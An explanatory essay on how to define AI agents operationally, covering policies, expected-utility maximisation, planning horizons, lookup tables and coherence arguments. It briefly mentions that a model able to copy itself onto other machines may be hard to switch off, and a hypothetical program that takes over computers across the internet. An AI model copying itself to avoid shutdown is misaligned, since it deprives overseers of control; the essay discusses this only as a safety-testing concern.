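# Operational definitions of agency for AI systems: policy, planning horizon and self-replication

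## What would an operational definition of an AI agent have to do?

In the loosest common sense, an AI agent is an AI system that acts in an environment to pursue a goal, rather than only producing an answer for a person to use. In recent years the term has mostly meant programs built around a large language model, a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next. These programs browse the web, run code or send email with little supervision. The word "agent" is much older, and researchers in various fields have applied it to things as different as thermostats and countries. An operational definition would specify which observations or tests decide whether a system is an agent.

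Under one candidate definition, an AI agent meets three conditions: it has a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for each situation; it chooses actions to maximise expected utility over several steps; and it can initiate its own copying or deployment. Each condition seems like something an observer could check.

### Where the idea comes from, and who needs it

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures so high that all the known gauges failed, and he had to ask how he could know what pressure he had reached. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), this problem and the shock of relativity theory led him to argue in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which people measure it. His main example was length. People can measure a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing a light signal.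 Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts and ought to have two names, though he would allow one name if both operations gave the same numbers wherever people could carry out both.

Most philosophers now regard operationalism as an extreme and outmoded theory of meaning, but a researcher can want tests for agents without believing that the tests are all the word means. Bridgman's point about names still applies. If one laboratory identifies agents by counting the actions a system takes unaided, and another by checking whether its choices fit a utility function, the two have measured different things until someone shows that the results agree.

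Anyone comparing AI agents needs a rule for which systems to include. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from 95 candidate products and documented 30. It required autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with the environment and generality, and it gave concrete tests for two of these. For complex goals, a system had to make at least three tool calls (requests to run an outside program, such as a web search) reliably on its own, starting from a high-level instruction. For interaction, it needed write access to a computer and the ability to choose its tools. The requirements for autonomy and generality leave more to judgement. The annotators worked from public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments, so even the tool-call test depended largely on what developers had disclosed.

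Safety results also need an operational definition. An evaluation might find that agents often take actions nobody authorised. Whether that finding applies to another product depends on what the tested systems had in common, which the word "agent" alone does not specify.

Lawmakers also need a way to distinguish AI agents from other software. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports on the Stop Rogue AI Act, a US House bill of September 2026. The bill would have the federal standards institute write guidelines, voluntary for most organisations, that call for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents". Anyone compiling such an inventory would have to decide whether to include systems such as spam filters.

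### How people use the word now

In its broadest usage, an agent is something that acts in an environment. Poole and Mackworth define it this way in *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, and their examples are worms, dogs, thermostats, aeroplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries. A later chapter of the first edition, under the heading *Agents*, also includes the wind, gravity and a lamp. In the second edition, the matching list in *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* drops the wind and gravity, keeps the lamp and adds the corporation. The definition is deliberately broad because Poole and Mackworth wanted one framework for everything that acts. They separated "purposive" agents, which have preferences, from the rest, which they grouped as nature.

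Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that such breadth has become a problem. She opens with two papers from one AI conference, both with "agent" in the title. One describes a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions, and the other describes agents that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Companies also define the word differently. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves it for systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, applies it wherever a language model decides the control flow of an application. LangChain's definition would include a customer-service program whose model makes a single choice, between the billing menu and the repairs menu. Bent says the confusion extends to benchmarks, because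 each suite tests the components its designers happened to have in mind.

The complaint dates back to at least 1995, when the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, quoted by Bent, warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". Related words still have no settled meaning. Bent uses "agentic" to mean agent-like, whereas the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves "agentic AI" for systems made of several co-ordinated agents that work on complex objectives over long periods.

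She proposes three minimum requirements: a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour that involves planning over several steps, and a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three are then rated on five dimensions, including autonomy and learning. This is a clear improvement on the usage she describes, but the boundary is still inconsistent. She asks for goals that adapt to the environment rather than fixed optimisation targets, yet she rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, whose only goal is cleaning, as an agent at the lowest level of goal-directedness.

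### The vocabulary, with a cleaning robot

A robot of that kind is enough to introduce the terms in the three-part definition. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives most of them in standard mathematical form.

Suppose the robot has three hours left in its working day. Each hour it can take one of two *actions*, cleaning a room or recharging. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the battery's charge. The robot can't observe the charge directly and relies on a gauge that is right nine times in ten. Each gauge reading is an *observation*, and the record of all readings and actions so far is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives an action for each state or for each history. "Recharge whenever the gauge reads low, otherwise clean" is a policy, and so is "always clean".

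*Utility* is a numerical score for how things turn out; let it be the number of rooms clean by the end of the day. Now suppose that the battery is in fact low. Cleaning on a low battery finishes the room, but then there is an 80 per cent chance that the robot goes flat and does nothing more that day. Otherwise it carries on, still low, with the same risk after the next room. Recharging uses up an hour and gives enough power for two rooms. *Expected utility* is the average of the utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

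- If the robot cleans for as long as it can, it expects 1 + 0.2 + (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.24 rooms.
- If it recharges first and then cleans, it expects 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 rooms.

A robot that maximises expected utility over the three hours will therefore recharge. In Levine's notation, π is the policy, τ is a whole course of events and u(τ) is the utility of that course of events. The robot follows the policy π that makes the expected utility, E[u(τ)], largest.

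Whether cleaning or recharging is better depends on how many steps count, a number known as the *planning horizon*. Cleaning is better over one hour, by one room to none, and over two hours, by 1.2 to 1. Recharging is better only when the horizon reaches three hours. The choice also depends on the 80 per cent figure, which is part of the robot's *world-model*, its account of how its surroundings behave and how its actions change them. A world-model can be wrong, as in Levine's example of a delivery drone that has a harmless goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address.

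### The three-part definition and its sources

No published definition appears to combine all three parts, which come from different fields. Staufer and colleagues list some of the fields in which notions of artificial agency developed, including cybernetics, artificial life, rational agency, software engineering and reinforcement learning. The three parts draw on fields both on that list and outside it.

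The policy criterion comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In that field, "agent" means whatever selects the actions, and the policy is the rule for selecting them based on the state. Training improves this rule. A system meets the criterion if its actions depend on the state through such a rule.

The horizon criterion requires a system to maximise expected utility over more than one step. Expected utility comes from decision theory and economics, where it is a standard of rational choice under uncertainty, and the multi-step requirement comes from planning research. The one-hour version of the cleaning robot would fail this criterion.

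The replication criterion comes from both theoretical biology and AI safety testing. In biology, Stuart Kauffman made self-reproduction part of his definition of an autonomous agent. AI safety testers worry about copying because a model that can set up a running copy of itself on another machine may be hard to switch off. A system meets the criterion if it can start its own copying or deployment, even if it has never done so.

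### Necessary, sufficient, and a matter of degree

A condition is *necessary* for being an agent if every agent meets it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it is an agent. A condition can be one without being the other. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) offers a measurable condition that is explicitly necessary but perhaps not sufficient, so a system that fails it is not an agent, while one that meets it might not be an agent either.

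On the strongest reading of the three-part definition, each part is necessary for agency and all three together are sufficient. An undoubted agent that lacks one part would show that the part is not necessary, and an undoubted non-agent that has all three would show that they are not sufficient. Such counterexamples count less against weaker readings, such as one that treats each part as evidence of agency but not as a requirement for it.

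Definitions also differ on whether agency is a yes-or-no property. Levine says it comes in degrees, with a thermostat low on the scale, a chess engine higher, and a human being, who chooses and revises goals over decades, higher still. Bent combines a minimum with a scale above it. So does *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which calls its minimum "a floor, not a score" and requires five elements, including standing intent and feedback with revision, but accepts them in partial form.

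A graded property can still support a yes-or-no rule if someone picks a cut-off. The AI Agent Index sets its cut-off at three tool calls. Nothing important changes between the second call and the third, and the number is defensible only because an index needs some cut-off. The horizon criterion's cut-off of "more than one" step is open to the same objection, since it is the smallest available and may not be the most useful.

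### Four tests for a definition

A good definition should sort the clear cases correctly. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Bent quotes, thinks that prompting a model once is clearly not an agent, while a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is. He sees a grey zone between them, and a definition should not be faulted for classifying those cases in an unpopular way. But people disagree about which cases are clear. Poole and Mackworth treat a thermostat as a textbook example of an agent, which many engineers would find absurd. *Active Inference* (2026) aims for a definition that is neither so simple that it misses what people mean by agency nor so human-like that nobody could implement it in software.

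An observer should also be able to check whether a system meets the definition. Whether they can may depend on whether they have access only to the system's behaviour or also to its logs and internal workings. Bent's requirement of a persistent representation is hard to verify from outside, and she acknowledges that the field still needs measurable standards. Goals may be even harder to verify. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the third edition of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth treat whether an agent has purposes as a modelling assumption. A drug-sniffing dog may count as having purposes in one model and as part of the environment in another. If they are right, observing the dog can't establish whether it has purposes until the observer has chosen a model, and any test that mentions goals or utility has the same problem.

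A definition has to exclude something to be informative. Legal definitions are prone to being too broad, because drafters would rather include too much than leave a gap. The Office of Senator Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) proposes a federal registry of trusted agents. It defines an agent as any system that senses its surroundings and makes decisions towards a set goal with little human supervision, whether it acts autonomously or follows "preestablished rules or objectives". Read literally, this includes a garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor.

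A definition should also suit its purpose, so different purposes may call for different definitions. Staufer and colleagues left out narrow coding assistants because they wanted general-purpose products with wide impact. That exclusion would be a mistake in a company's security inventory, because a narrow program with access to the payroll system matters more than a general one with no access to company systems. Similarly, a system's ability to copy itself may be central for someone worried about shutting it down but irrelevant to someone comparing travel-booking assistants.

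### Six test cases

Six systems between them put pressure on every part of the three-part definition.

- A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off.
- A chess engine takes a position, searches through possible continuations and returns a move.
- A language model answers one prompt. It has no tools, and it keeps nothing once the answer is complete.
- The same language model runs in a *harness*, software that calls it in a loop and gives it tools and memory. Its *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the network, are identical to those in the previous case, so any difference in the verdict has to come from what surrounds the model.
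- A simple computer worm scans a network for machines with one particular flaw, copies itself onto any that it finds, and starts again from there. It learns nothing and follows the same few instructions everywhere.
- A bacterium such as *E. coli* compares the concentration of food around it now with the concentration a moment ago, keeps swimming if things are improving and tumbles in a random new direction more often if they are not. When it has grown enough, it divides.

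## Does having a policy make a system an agent?

A policy is a mathematical function, and an observer can write one down for almost anything that reacts to its surroundings. Having a policy is therefore weak evidence that a system is an agent. Several researchers have looked instead at how a system arrives at its actions, which is more informative but much harder to check.

### Policies over states and over histories

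Let S be the set of states and A the set of actions. A policy over states gives each state a probability distribution over actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. If every state has an action with probability 1, the policy is deterministic and is a function from S to A. The cleaning robot's "always clean" policy is deterministic, while a robot that tossed a coin to choose its action whenever its battery was half full would have a random policy.

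This version assumes that the system can observe the state. The cleaning robot can't, because its gauge is right only nine times in ten. A policy over histories covers such cases. The history at step t is h_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t), the observations and actions so far. The policy gives π(a_t | h_t), the probability of each action given that history.

Memory matters because different histories can end in the same observation. Suppose the battery is equally likely to be low or charged, and the robot reads the gauge twice before acting, with independent errors. After two low readings, the probability that the battery is low is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. After a high reading and then a low one, it is 50 per cent. A robot that uses only the latest reading has to act the same way in both cases, while a robot with memory can recharge in the first and clean in the second. Memory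 also makes up for sensors that are accurate but short-range. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum that tracks where it has been to avoid repeatedly cleaning the same spot.

A full history grows without limit, so real systems keep a summary of it. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, report on a global bank's comparison of ten agent products. They define a single agent as "a policy with explicit memory state":

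a_t = π(o_t, m_t; θ)

m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, o_t, a_t)

Here m_t is the memory at step t, θ is the underlying model and μ is the rule that updates the memory. The memory's starting contents and the history since then determine what it holds at each step, so this is a special case of a policy over histories. The main restriction is capacity, because b bits of memory can distinguish at most 2^b histories.

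### A language model in a harness

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test. The request is the first observation, and the harness puts it into the context, the text that the model receives as input. From the context and its weights, θ, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The harness samples from these probabilities repeatedly until it has a complete output, such as a command to run the test. That command is the action. The harness runs it, and the resulting error message is the next observation. To update the memory, the harness adds the command and the error message to the context, and it may also shorten older material or save notes to a file. It then calls the model again.

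The policy, π, belongs to the whole system rather than the model alone. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable text more likely to appear, changes π without changing the model's weights. So does adding a tool or changing the rule for trimming the context.

When the same model answers one prompt, the equations still apply, with an empty memory and a single step. An observer could instead count each piece of text as an action and the text so far as the history, which makes even a short answer a long series of actions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that judgements about agency always depend on such choices. It gives the example of a learning system that uses a neural network to process its observations. An observer could draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few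 layers. An operational definition therefore has to say where the boundary lies before anyone can apply its tests.

### How little the criterion excludes

Here are three policies for systems that few people would call agents in any demanding sense:

- A rock on level ground stays put: π(stay | s) = 1 for every state s.
- A thermostat set to 20 degrees reads the temperature T: π(on | T) = 1 if T is below 20, and π(off | T) = 1 otherwise.
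- A lookup table lists every history with an action beside it: π(h) is the action in row h.

Many thermostats have a slightly more complex policy. To avoid constant switching, they might turn the heater on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and leave it as it is in between. This policy requires one bit of memory and fits Ali and colleagues' equations exactly.

The policy criterion requires actions to depend on the state, which excludes a rock on level ground because its policy is constant. It does not exclude a rock on a slope, which slides if the push on it exceeds the friction and otherwise stays where it is, so its behavior depends on its surroundings. Requiring the system to adapt to its inputs would not help much either because, as Abel and colleagues point out, whether a state-to-action rule is adaptive depends on the observer. An observer who counts any change of output as adaptation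 will call the rule adaptive, but one who notices that the same input always produces the same output will call it fixed.

The formal definition doesn't distinguish an agent from its environment. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, notes that the usual set-up is symmetrical, because each side receives an input, updates its internal state and sends an output to the other. For example, a room takes the heater's setting as input and returns a temperature, so it has a policy towards the thermostat.

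### Systems that ignore their surroundings

The policy criterion may still be necessary for agency, even if it is far from sufficient. A welding arm that goes through the same twelve movements whether or not a car is in front of it formally has a policy over histories, one that depends only on how many steps have passed. The arm fails the policy criterion if "state" means the state of its surroundings, but passes if an observer counts its step counter as part of the state.

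It seems right that the system fails the test. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) quotes Russell and Norvig's textbook, which says that an agent "lacks autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning.

A harder case is a spacecraft computer that measures its position once, calculates a series of engine burns, and carries them out without measuring again. During the burns it behaves just like the welding arm, but its actions still depend on its surroundings, because a different starting position would have led to a different series. An observer could not tell the two machines apart from a single run and would have to vary the starting conditions. If dependence on one observation is enough, the criterion is plausibly necessary for agency, since it is hard to think of a clear example of an agent that would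 have done the same things whatever it had observed.

### Turner's case for saying "policy"

Researchers in reinforcement learning routinely call a trained network an agent. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks they should call it a policy until they know how it works. Once training stops, the weights and the sampling procedure together define a mapping from observations to probabilities over outputs, and "policy" is a neutral name for that mapping. Turner compares calling the network an agent to a detective calling a suspect "criminal". The word "agent" suggests planning and goals, and whether the network has those is what a safety researcher wants to find out.

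Turner also argues that the field chose the word "agent" for unrelated reasons. Researchers were calling policies agents by 1995, before deep learning, so the usage can't reflect a discovery that reinforcement learning makes large networks plan. He found most of the other evidence that it does so weak, including its success in games and robotics, which seem to call for autonomy, and its ability to strengthen behaviour that no human could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. He gives more weight to the likelihood that human brains learn in a similar way. He leans towards the view that reinforcement learning combines a model's existing abilities into the pursuit of goals, but he doesn't think this follows from the algorithm. He considers "agentic" a fair description once someone has shown that a network computes its outputs by, say, searching three steps ahead for a result that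 it represents internally.

One counter-argument is that different kinds of training leave a system different amounts of freedom. Training on prediction corrects a model at every piece of text. Reinforcement learning may give a single reward after a long series of actions, and a system may need to learn intermediate goals to earn any reward. This is a reason to expect planning more often in systems with sparse rewards, though researchers would still have to check each system for it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) also does not call most trained policies agents, but on different grounds. It counts the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy that results.

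Another reply is that calling a policy an agent is a category mistake, because a policy is a function and functions don't act. If there is an agent, it is the embodied system that repeatedly applies the function and has real or simulated inputs and outputs. On this view, a file of weights on a disk can't be an agent, but a model running in a harness might be. This seems right, and it explains how the two language-model cases can differ when the weights are identical. It doesn't settle Turner's question, though, because putting a bundle of reflexes in a robot body doesn't change what kind of policy it is.

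The term "policy" can also mislead. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a component called the policy network, which only suggests promising moves. A tree search then determines the move. AlphaZero's policy in the formal sense is the entire mapping from position to move, including the search.

### When does good performance imply an agent's structure?

An outside observer can usually see what a system does but not how it computes. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth returned to the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), and Altair then tried to make it precise.

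Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has three internal parts. A world-model starts out ignorant and improves as observations come in. A planner proposes actions and uses the world-model to predict their outcomes. A representation of the agent's values then selects an outcome, and so an action. The calculation for the cleaning robot had the same parts: a world-model (the 80 per cent risk of going flat), a planner (the comparison of two plans) and values (the count of clean rooms). Like Turner, Altair uses "policy" for anything that may or may not turn out to be an agent.

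Altair then imagines running every policy in some large class in every environment in another class, discarding those that perform badly, and asking what structure the remaining policies must have. The environments need to be varied, because simple tricks can work in simple ones. In mazes without loops, for example, a policy of keeping to the left-hand wall always reaches the exit. Altair hopes for a theorem that would give a minimum degree of agent structure based on a system's size, its running time and the gap between its performance and the ideal. Ideally this minimum would approach its highest value as the running time grew, the gap closed and the size limit tightened, provided that an agent could still fit within the limit. He had not defined most of these quantities and did not yet regard the result as even a conjecture. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, from Altair's research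 group, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem that covers only the world model.

Alex Flint raised two difficulties in reply to Wentworth. One is that a system's world model and planner might not be separable. Flint sketched an algorithm that starts with a rough plan, then repeatedly samples many possible world models, scores each against the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly for each, giving more weight to models that score better. It should eventually reach the same plan as a system with a separate model and planner, but it needs more computation and never stores an overall picture of the world. A theorem might therefore have to be limited to showing that efficient systems keep the parts separate, or else allow for parts that no one could locate.

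Flint also raised the case of a program that waits 24 hours and then uses an unknown software flaw to take over computers across the internet. It has a large effect on the world without any model or plan, much like the worm among the six test cases. Adam Jermyn answered that the program steers the world only until someone patches the flaw, whereas a system that could model and plan would look for another. Wentworth agreed that robustness belongs in the problem and said he had originally meant to include it. Jermyn's answer is persuasive, but it makes the test more demanding because the observer has to see how the system copes when its usual method stops working.

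Altair's structure is also narrower than much ordinary usage. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists "reactive" designs, which have no symbolic world-model, among the common agent architectures, and names the roboticist Rodney Brooks as their leading proponent. A purely reactive system can handle only situations that its designers anticipated. Current language-model agents are harder to classify because, according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), they often contain pieces of a world-model scattered across prompts, weights, tools and controller code. Someone looking for Altair's three parts would have to examine the harness as well as the network.

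Dovetail thinks either answer would be useful. If the conjecture is mostly true, observers could bound how agentic a system is from its behaviour alone. If it is false, some systems could perform well in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. That expectation is questionable, because a system that reliably causes harm is dangerous whatever its structure, although one that can't plan may be easier to stop.

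### The lookup-table objection

A lookup table could match the behavior of any successful policy without having any of Altair's three parts. In principle, someone could build the table by recording what the policy does after every possible history.

The table would be enormous. Suppose a system receives one of 10 possible observations at each step and acts for 20 steps. If the policy is deterministic, the earlier observations determine its past actions, so the table needs only one row for each possible sequence of observations. That means 10 rows for the first step, 100 for the second and 10^20 for the last. At one byte per row, the rows for the last step would fill 100 million terabytes. Doubling the number of steps would square the number of rows for the last step, to 10^40.

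*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) uses a similar count to criticise philosophers for assuming such tables. A book listing the sum of every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10^200 entries, while the largest store anyone could then build held about 10^20 numbers. A pamphlet with a small table for adding single digits and a few rules for carrying would give the same answers, and Levesque argues that anyone who memorised it would have learned to add.

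Altair therefore suggests an upper limit on the length of a policy's description. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood (2025) calculated when a program is too short to be a lookup table. A table must store a code for every input and output it gets right. If all the inputs and outputs are different, N tested pairs take up at least 2N × log₂(2N) bits, however the entries are compressed. By this formula, a program of one million bits that answers about 31,400 such tests correctly can't be a lookup table.

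Limiting a program's size rules out a pure lookup table, but it doesn't show that the program has a world-model, a planner or values. The wall-follower in the maze is very short and has none of them. Harwood notes that a program might compute some other function that matches the expected one on the tested inputs. It might also combine computation with a table. To find the square of a number's last digit, for example, a program could extract the digit and look up its square in a table with ten rows. No language model could store a row for every possible prompt, yet commenters on *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) still disagree about whether these models carry out general search or combine many shallow heuristics.

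Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) criticised proposals to give robots a ready-made action for every situation, and concluded that a robot has to do some of its thinking at run time. With n on-off sensors there are 2^n situations, and Ginsberg showed that there are far too many possible plans for small circuits to cover. A typical plan needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with n. But useful plans may not be typical. A thermostat with a million possible readings needs only one comparison, and Ginsberg accepted that a compact plan was possible in principle if the sensors supplied the right information.

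An agent might have produced the contents of even a complete table. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) considered the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary table for an hour of conversation, which he estimated would have about 10^17,500 nodes. He argued that such a table could be an optimised version of an intelligent program, converted automatically into table form. If so, no one can assume that the table lacks the program's intelligence. Likewise, a table made from a planner would contain the results of planning, although using it would involve no planning. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the definition covers how the table was made.

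### Policy generators

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) argues that an ordinary process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal by generating its course of action at run time. He defines an agent as a computational entity with four components, (G, Π, M, E). G is a goal, which may be vague or change. M is memory that persists across interactions, and E is the set of available actions and observations. Π is a *policy generator*, which determines what to do from the goal, observations, memory and available tools, without being given a complete model of the task in advance.

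Foster's definition excludes many systems. One of his examples is a Kubernetes operator, a program that monitors a cluster of computers and corrects any departure from a desired configuration. It runs for long periods without supervision, but a developer wrote its responses beforehand. All six test cases satisfy the policy criterion, but only one clearly satisfies Foster's definition. He addresses the stateless language model directly, and the other verdicts come from applying his definition.

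| System | Agent under Foster's definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Its designer fixed the response to every temperature |
| Chess engine | No, but close | It works out its moves at run time, within rules that programmers fully specified |
| Language model, one prompt | No | It has no lasting memory and pursues no goal across interactions |
| Language model in a harness | Yes, if it chooses its own steps | It composes actions towards a goal and revises them after feedback |
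| Computer worm | No | It repeats the same instructions on every machine |
| *E. coli* | No | Evolution fixed its rule for swimming and tumbling, and it is not a computational entity |

These classifications are close to how engineers now use the word "agent", but the chess engine is a difficult case. It may examine millions of continuations before it moves, yet it ranks below a language model that chooses its next command without planning ahead. Foster ranks it lower because a conventional planner searches within a model it has been given, while a newer agent must also discover what its tools do and which observations matter. His definition therefore gives more weight to breadth than to foresight.

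A more basic objection is that a policy generator is itself a policy. Foster acknowledges that a language model is a fixed function once it is in use. Together, the model and its harness define a fixed probability of each action after each history, which is all that π(a_t | h_t) requires. Policy generators differ from other policies in how much their designers had to settle in advance. Foster treats this difference as a continuum from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to open-ended generators. He places agency at the far end, where a system works out most of its behaviour at run time.

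An observer could learn something about the difference by giving a system a goal and a tool that did not exist when its designers finished work. A Kubernetes operator could not respond to either, while a capable language-model agent could read the tool's instructions and try it. Foster doesn't propose this test. He offers the four components as a conceptual decomposition and deliberately leaves open the form of Π and the meaning of goal satisfaction. The goal is the harder of the two to test, because for any policy, someone can construct a utility function that the policy maximises.

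## Can behaviour show that a system maximises expected utility?

Every policy maximises some utility function, so behaviour alone cannot show that a system maximises none, although it can sometimes show that the system fails to maximise a particular one, such as the number of clean rooms. The horizon criterion therefore excludes nothing unless the set of allowed utility functions is restricted. Researchers have proposed two such restrictions, and both replace the yes-or-no question with a measure of how well a goal explains the system's behaviour.

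### Working out utilities from choices

The hope of inferring utility from behaviour rests on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. L ≻ M means that the system strictly prefers lottery L to lottery M, and L ≽ M means that it either prefers L or is indifferent. The theorem assumes four axioms:

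- **Completeness.** For any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, so the system can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity.** If L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse. That is, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
- **Independence.** If L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for any N and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one the system prefers.

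If a system's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

where L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under L and the sums run over all outcomes. As Levine notes, u is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale.

The theorem leads to a procedure for measuring utility. Suppose a cleaning robot prefers two clean rooms to one, and one to none. Let two clean rooms have a utility of 1 and none a utility of 0. An observer offers the robot a choice between one clean room for certain and a lottery that gives two with probability p and otherwise none. If the robot switches to the lottery when p passes 0.6, one clean room has a utility of 0.6. This looks like the kind of operation Bridgman wanted to use to define every concept, but it works only if the robot believes the probabilities it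 is offered, and the observer can't see what it believes.

### The argument from lost money

The main argument for expecting capable systems to obey the axioms is that a system that breaks them can lose money and get nothing in return. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of a trader who starts with an apple. The trader pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The trader is back to having an apple but is three pence poorer. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, and someone who knew about them could repeat the trades until the trader's money ran out.

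These are called *coherence arguments*. Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, used them to predict that advanced AI systems should come to satisfy the axioms, and so behave as if they maximised expected utility. They reasoned that developers and markets will put great effort into making AI systems competent, and that being open to exploitation is a form of incompetence. Levine more cautiously says that competition may select for agents that are well described by an objective, even if nobody designed them that way.

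Bales distinguishes the claim that a system contains a utility function and calculates with it from the weaker claim that the system chooses as if it did. The theorem supports only the weaker claim. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate the difference with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without a tree search, so "it wants to win" is a good short description of its play, although it only reacts to the current position. Conversely, a cleaning robot could calculate expected utilities perfectly but use a world-model so wrong that it never cleaned a room. Consistent choices therefore do not establish whether a system computes a maximum, because that depends on its internal workings.

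### Bales's objections

Bales rejects even the weaker prediction. His first objection is that the money-losing argument doesn't cover all four axioms. Philosophers have offered versions for completeness (though this one is disputed), transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. A robot violates continuity if, for example, it prefers a clean building to a half-clean one and a half-clean one to a fire, but won't accept any risk of fire, however small, to get a clean building. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of fire, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. This may be unwise, but the robot gets a lower risk of fire in return, so it isn't a guaranteed loss.

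He also doubts that advanced systems will avoid all exploitation. Inconsistent preferences harm a system only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. A swindler can usually find an easier method, such as lying. Exact maximisation over a detailed model of the world is also computationally intractable, and the effort a system spends on removing cycles from its preferences could instead go into something like understanding the stock market better.

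Company boards provide some evidence for this view. Suppose that Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle. Boards face intense competition and still use majority voting. Bales treats this only as suggestive evidence about future AI, but it also bears on the definition of agency, because Poole and Mackworth count companies as agents. If they are right, a system can be an agent even though its choices are sometimes cyclic, so agency does not require strictly maximising utility over such options.

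The coherence argument supports only a tendency. Bales accepts that pressure to be competent may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they meet often or in which someone is likely to exploit them. His remaining objection is more damaging for an operational definition. Even if a system behaved as if it maximised expected utility, an observer could not infer anything about what it does from that fact alone.

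### Every policy is optimal for some utility function

The proof is short. Take any deterministic policy π and any number of steps N. For each complete history h = (o₁, a₁, …, o_N, a_N), define

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π gives at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π produces only matching histories, whatever the environment does, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so π maximises expected utility.

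A similar construction works for a random policy. Let u(h) = 1 if π gives every action in h a probability above zero. The policy again scores 1, although other policies may tie with it.

By this standard, a rock on level ground maximises expected utility, because it always does what "stay put" prescribes. Requiring more than one step doesn't exclude the rock, since N can be as large as anyone likes. The trader who loses three pence is also a maximiser. Bales points out that the trader may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences form a cycle only if an apple counts as the same outcome at all three times. Whether a system satisfies the four axioms therefore depends on how finely the observer describes the outcomes.

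The function in the proof is strange because it assigns value to the system's own actions rather than to their effects, and because writing it down means writing down the whole policy. Each oddity suggests a way to exclude it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that a researcher can either prevent utility from depending on the system's actions or penalise complex utility functions. They chose the first option. Orseau and colleagues' method can penalise complexity, although their experiment used a short list of possible goals instead.

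### Why behaviour can't fix goals and beliefs together

Suppose a robot enters the left-hand of two rooms. It may want to reach its charger and believe the charger is on the left, or it may want to avoid the charger and believe it is on the right. Showing the robot where the charger is and watching what it does next would normally help an observer tell which, but this assumes that the robot updates its beliefs and acts on them sensibly, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

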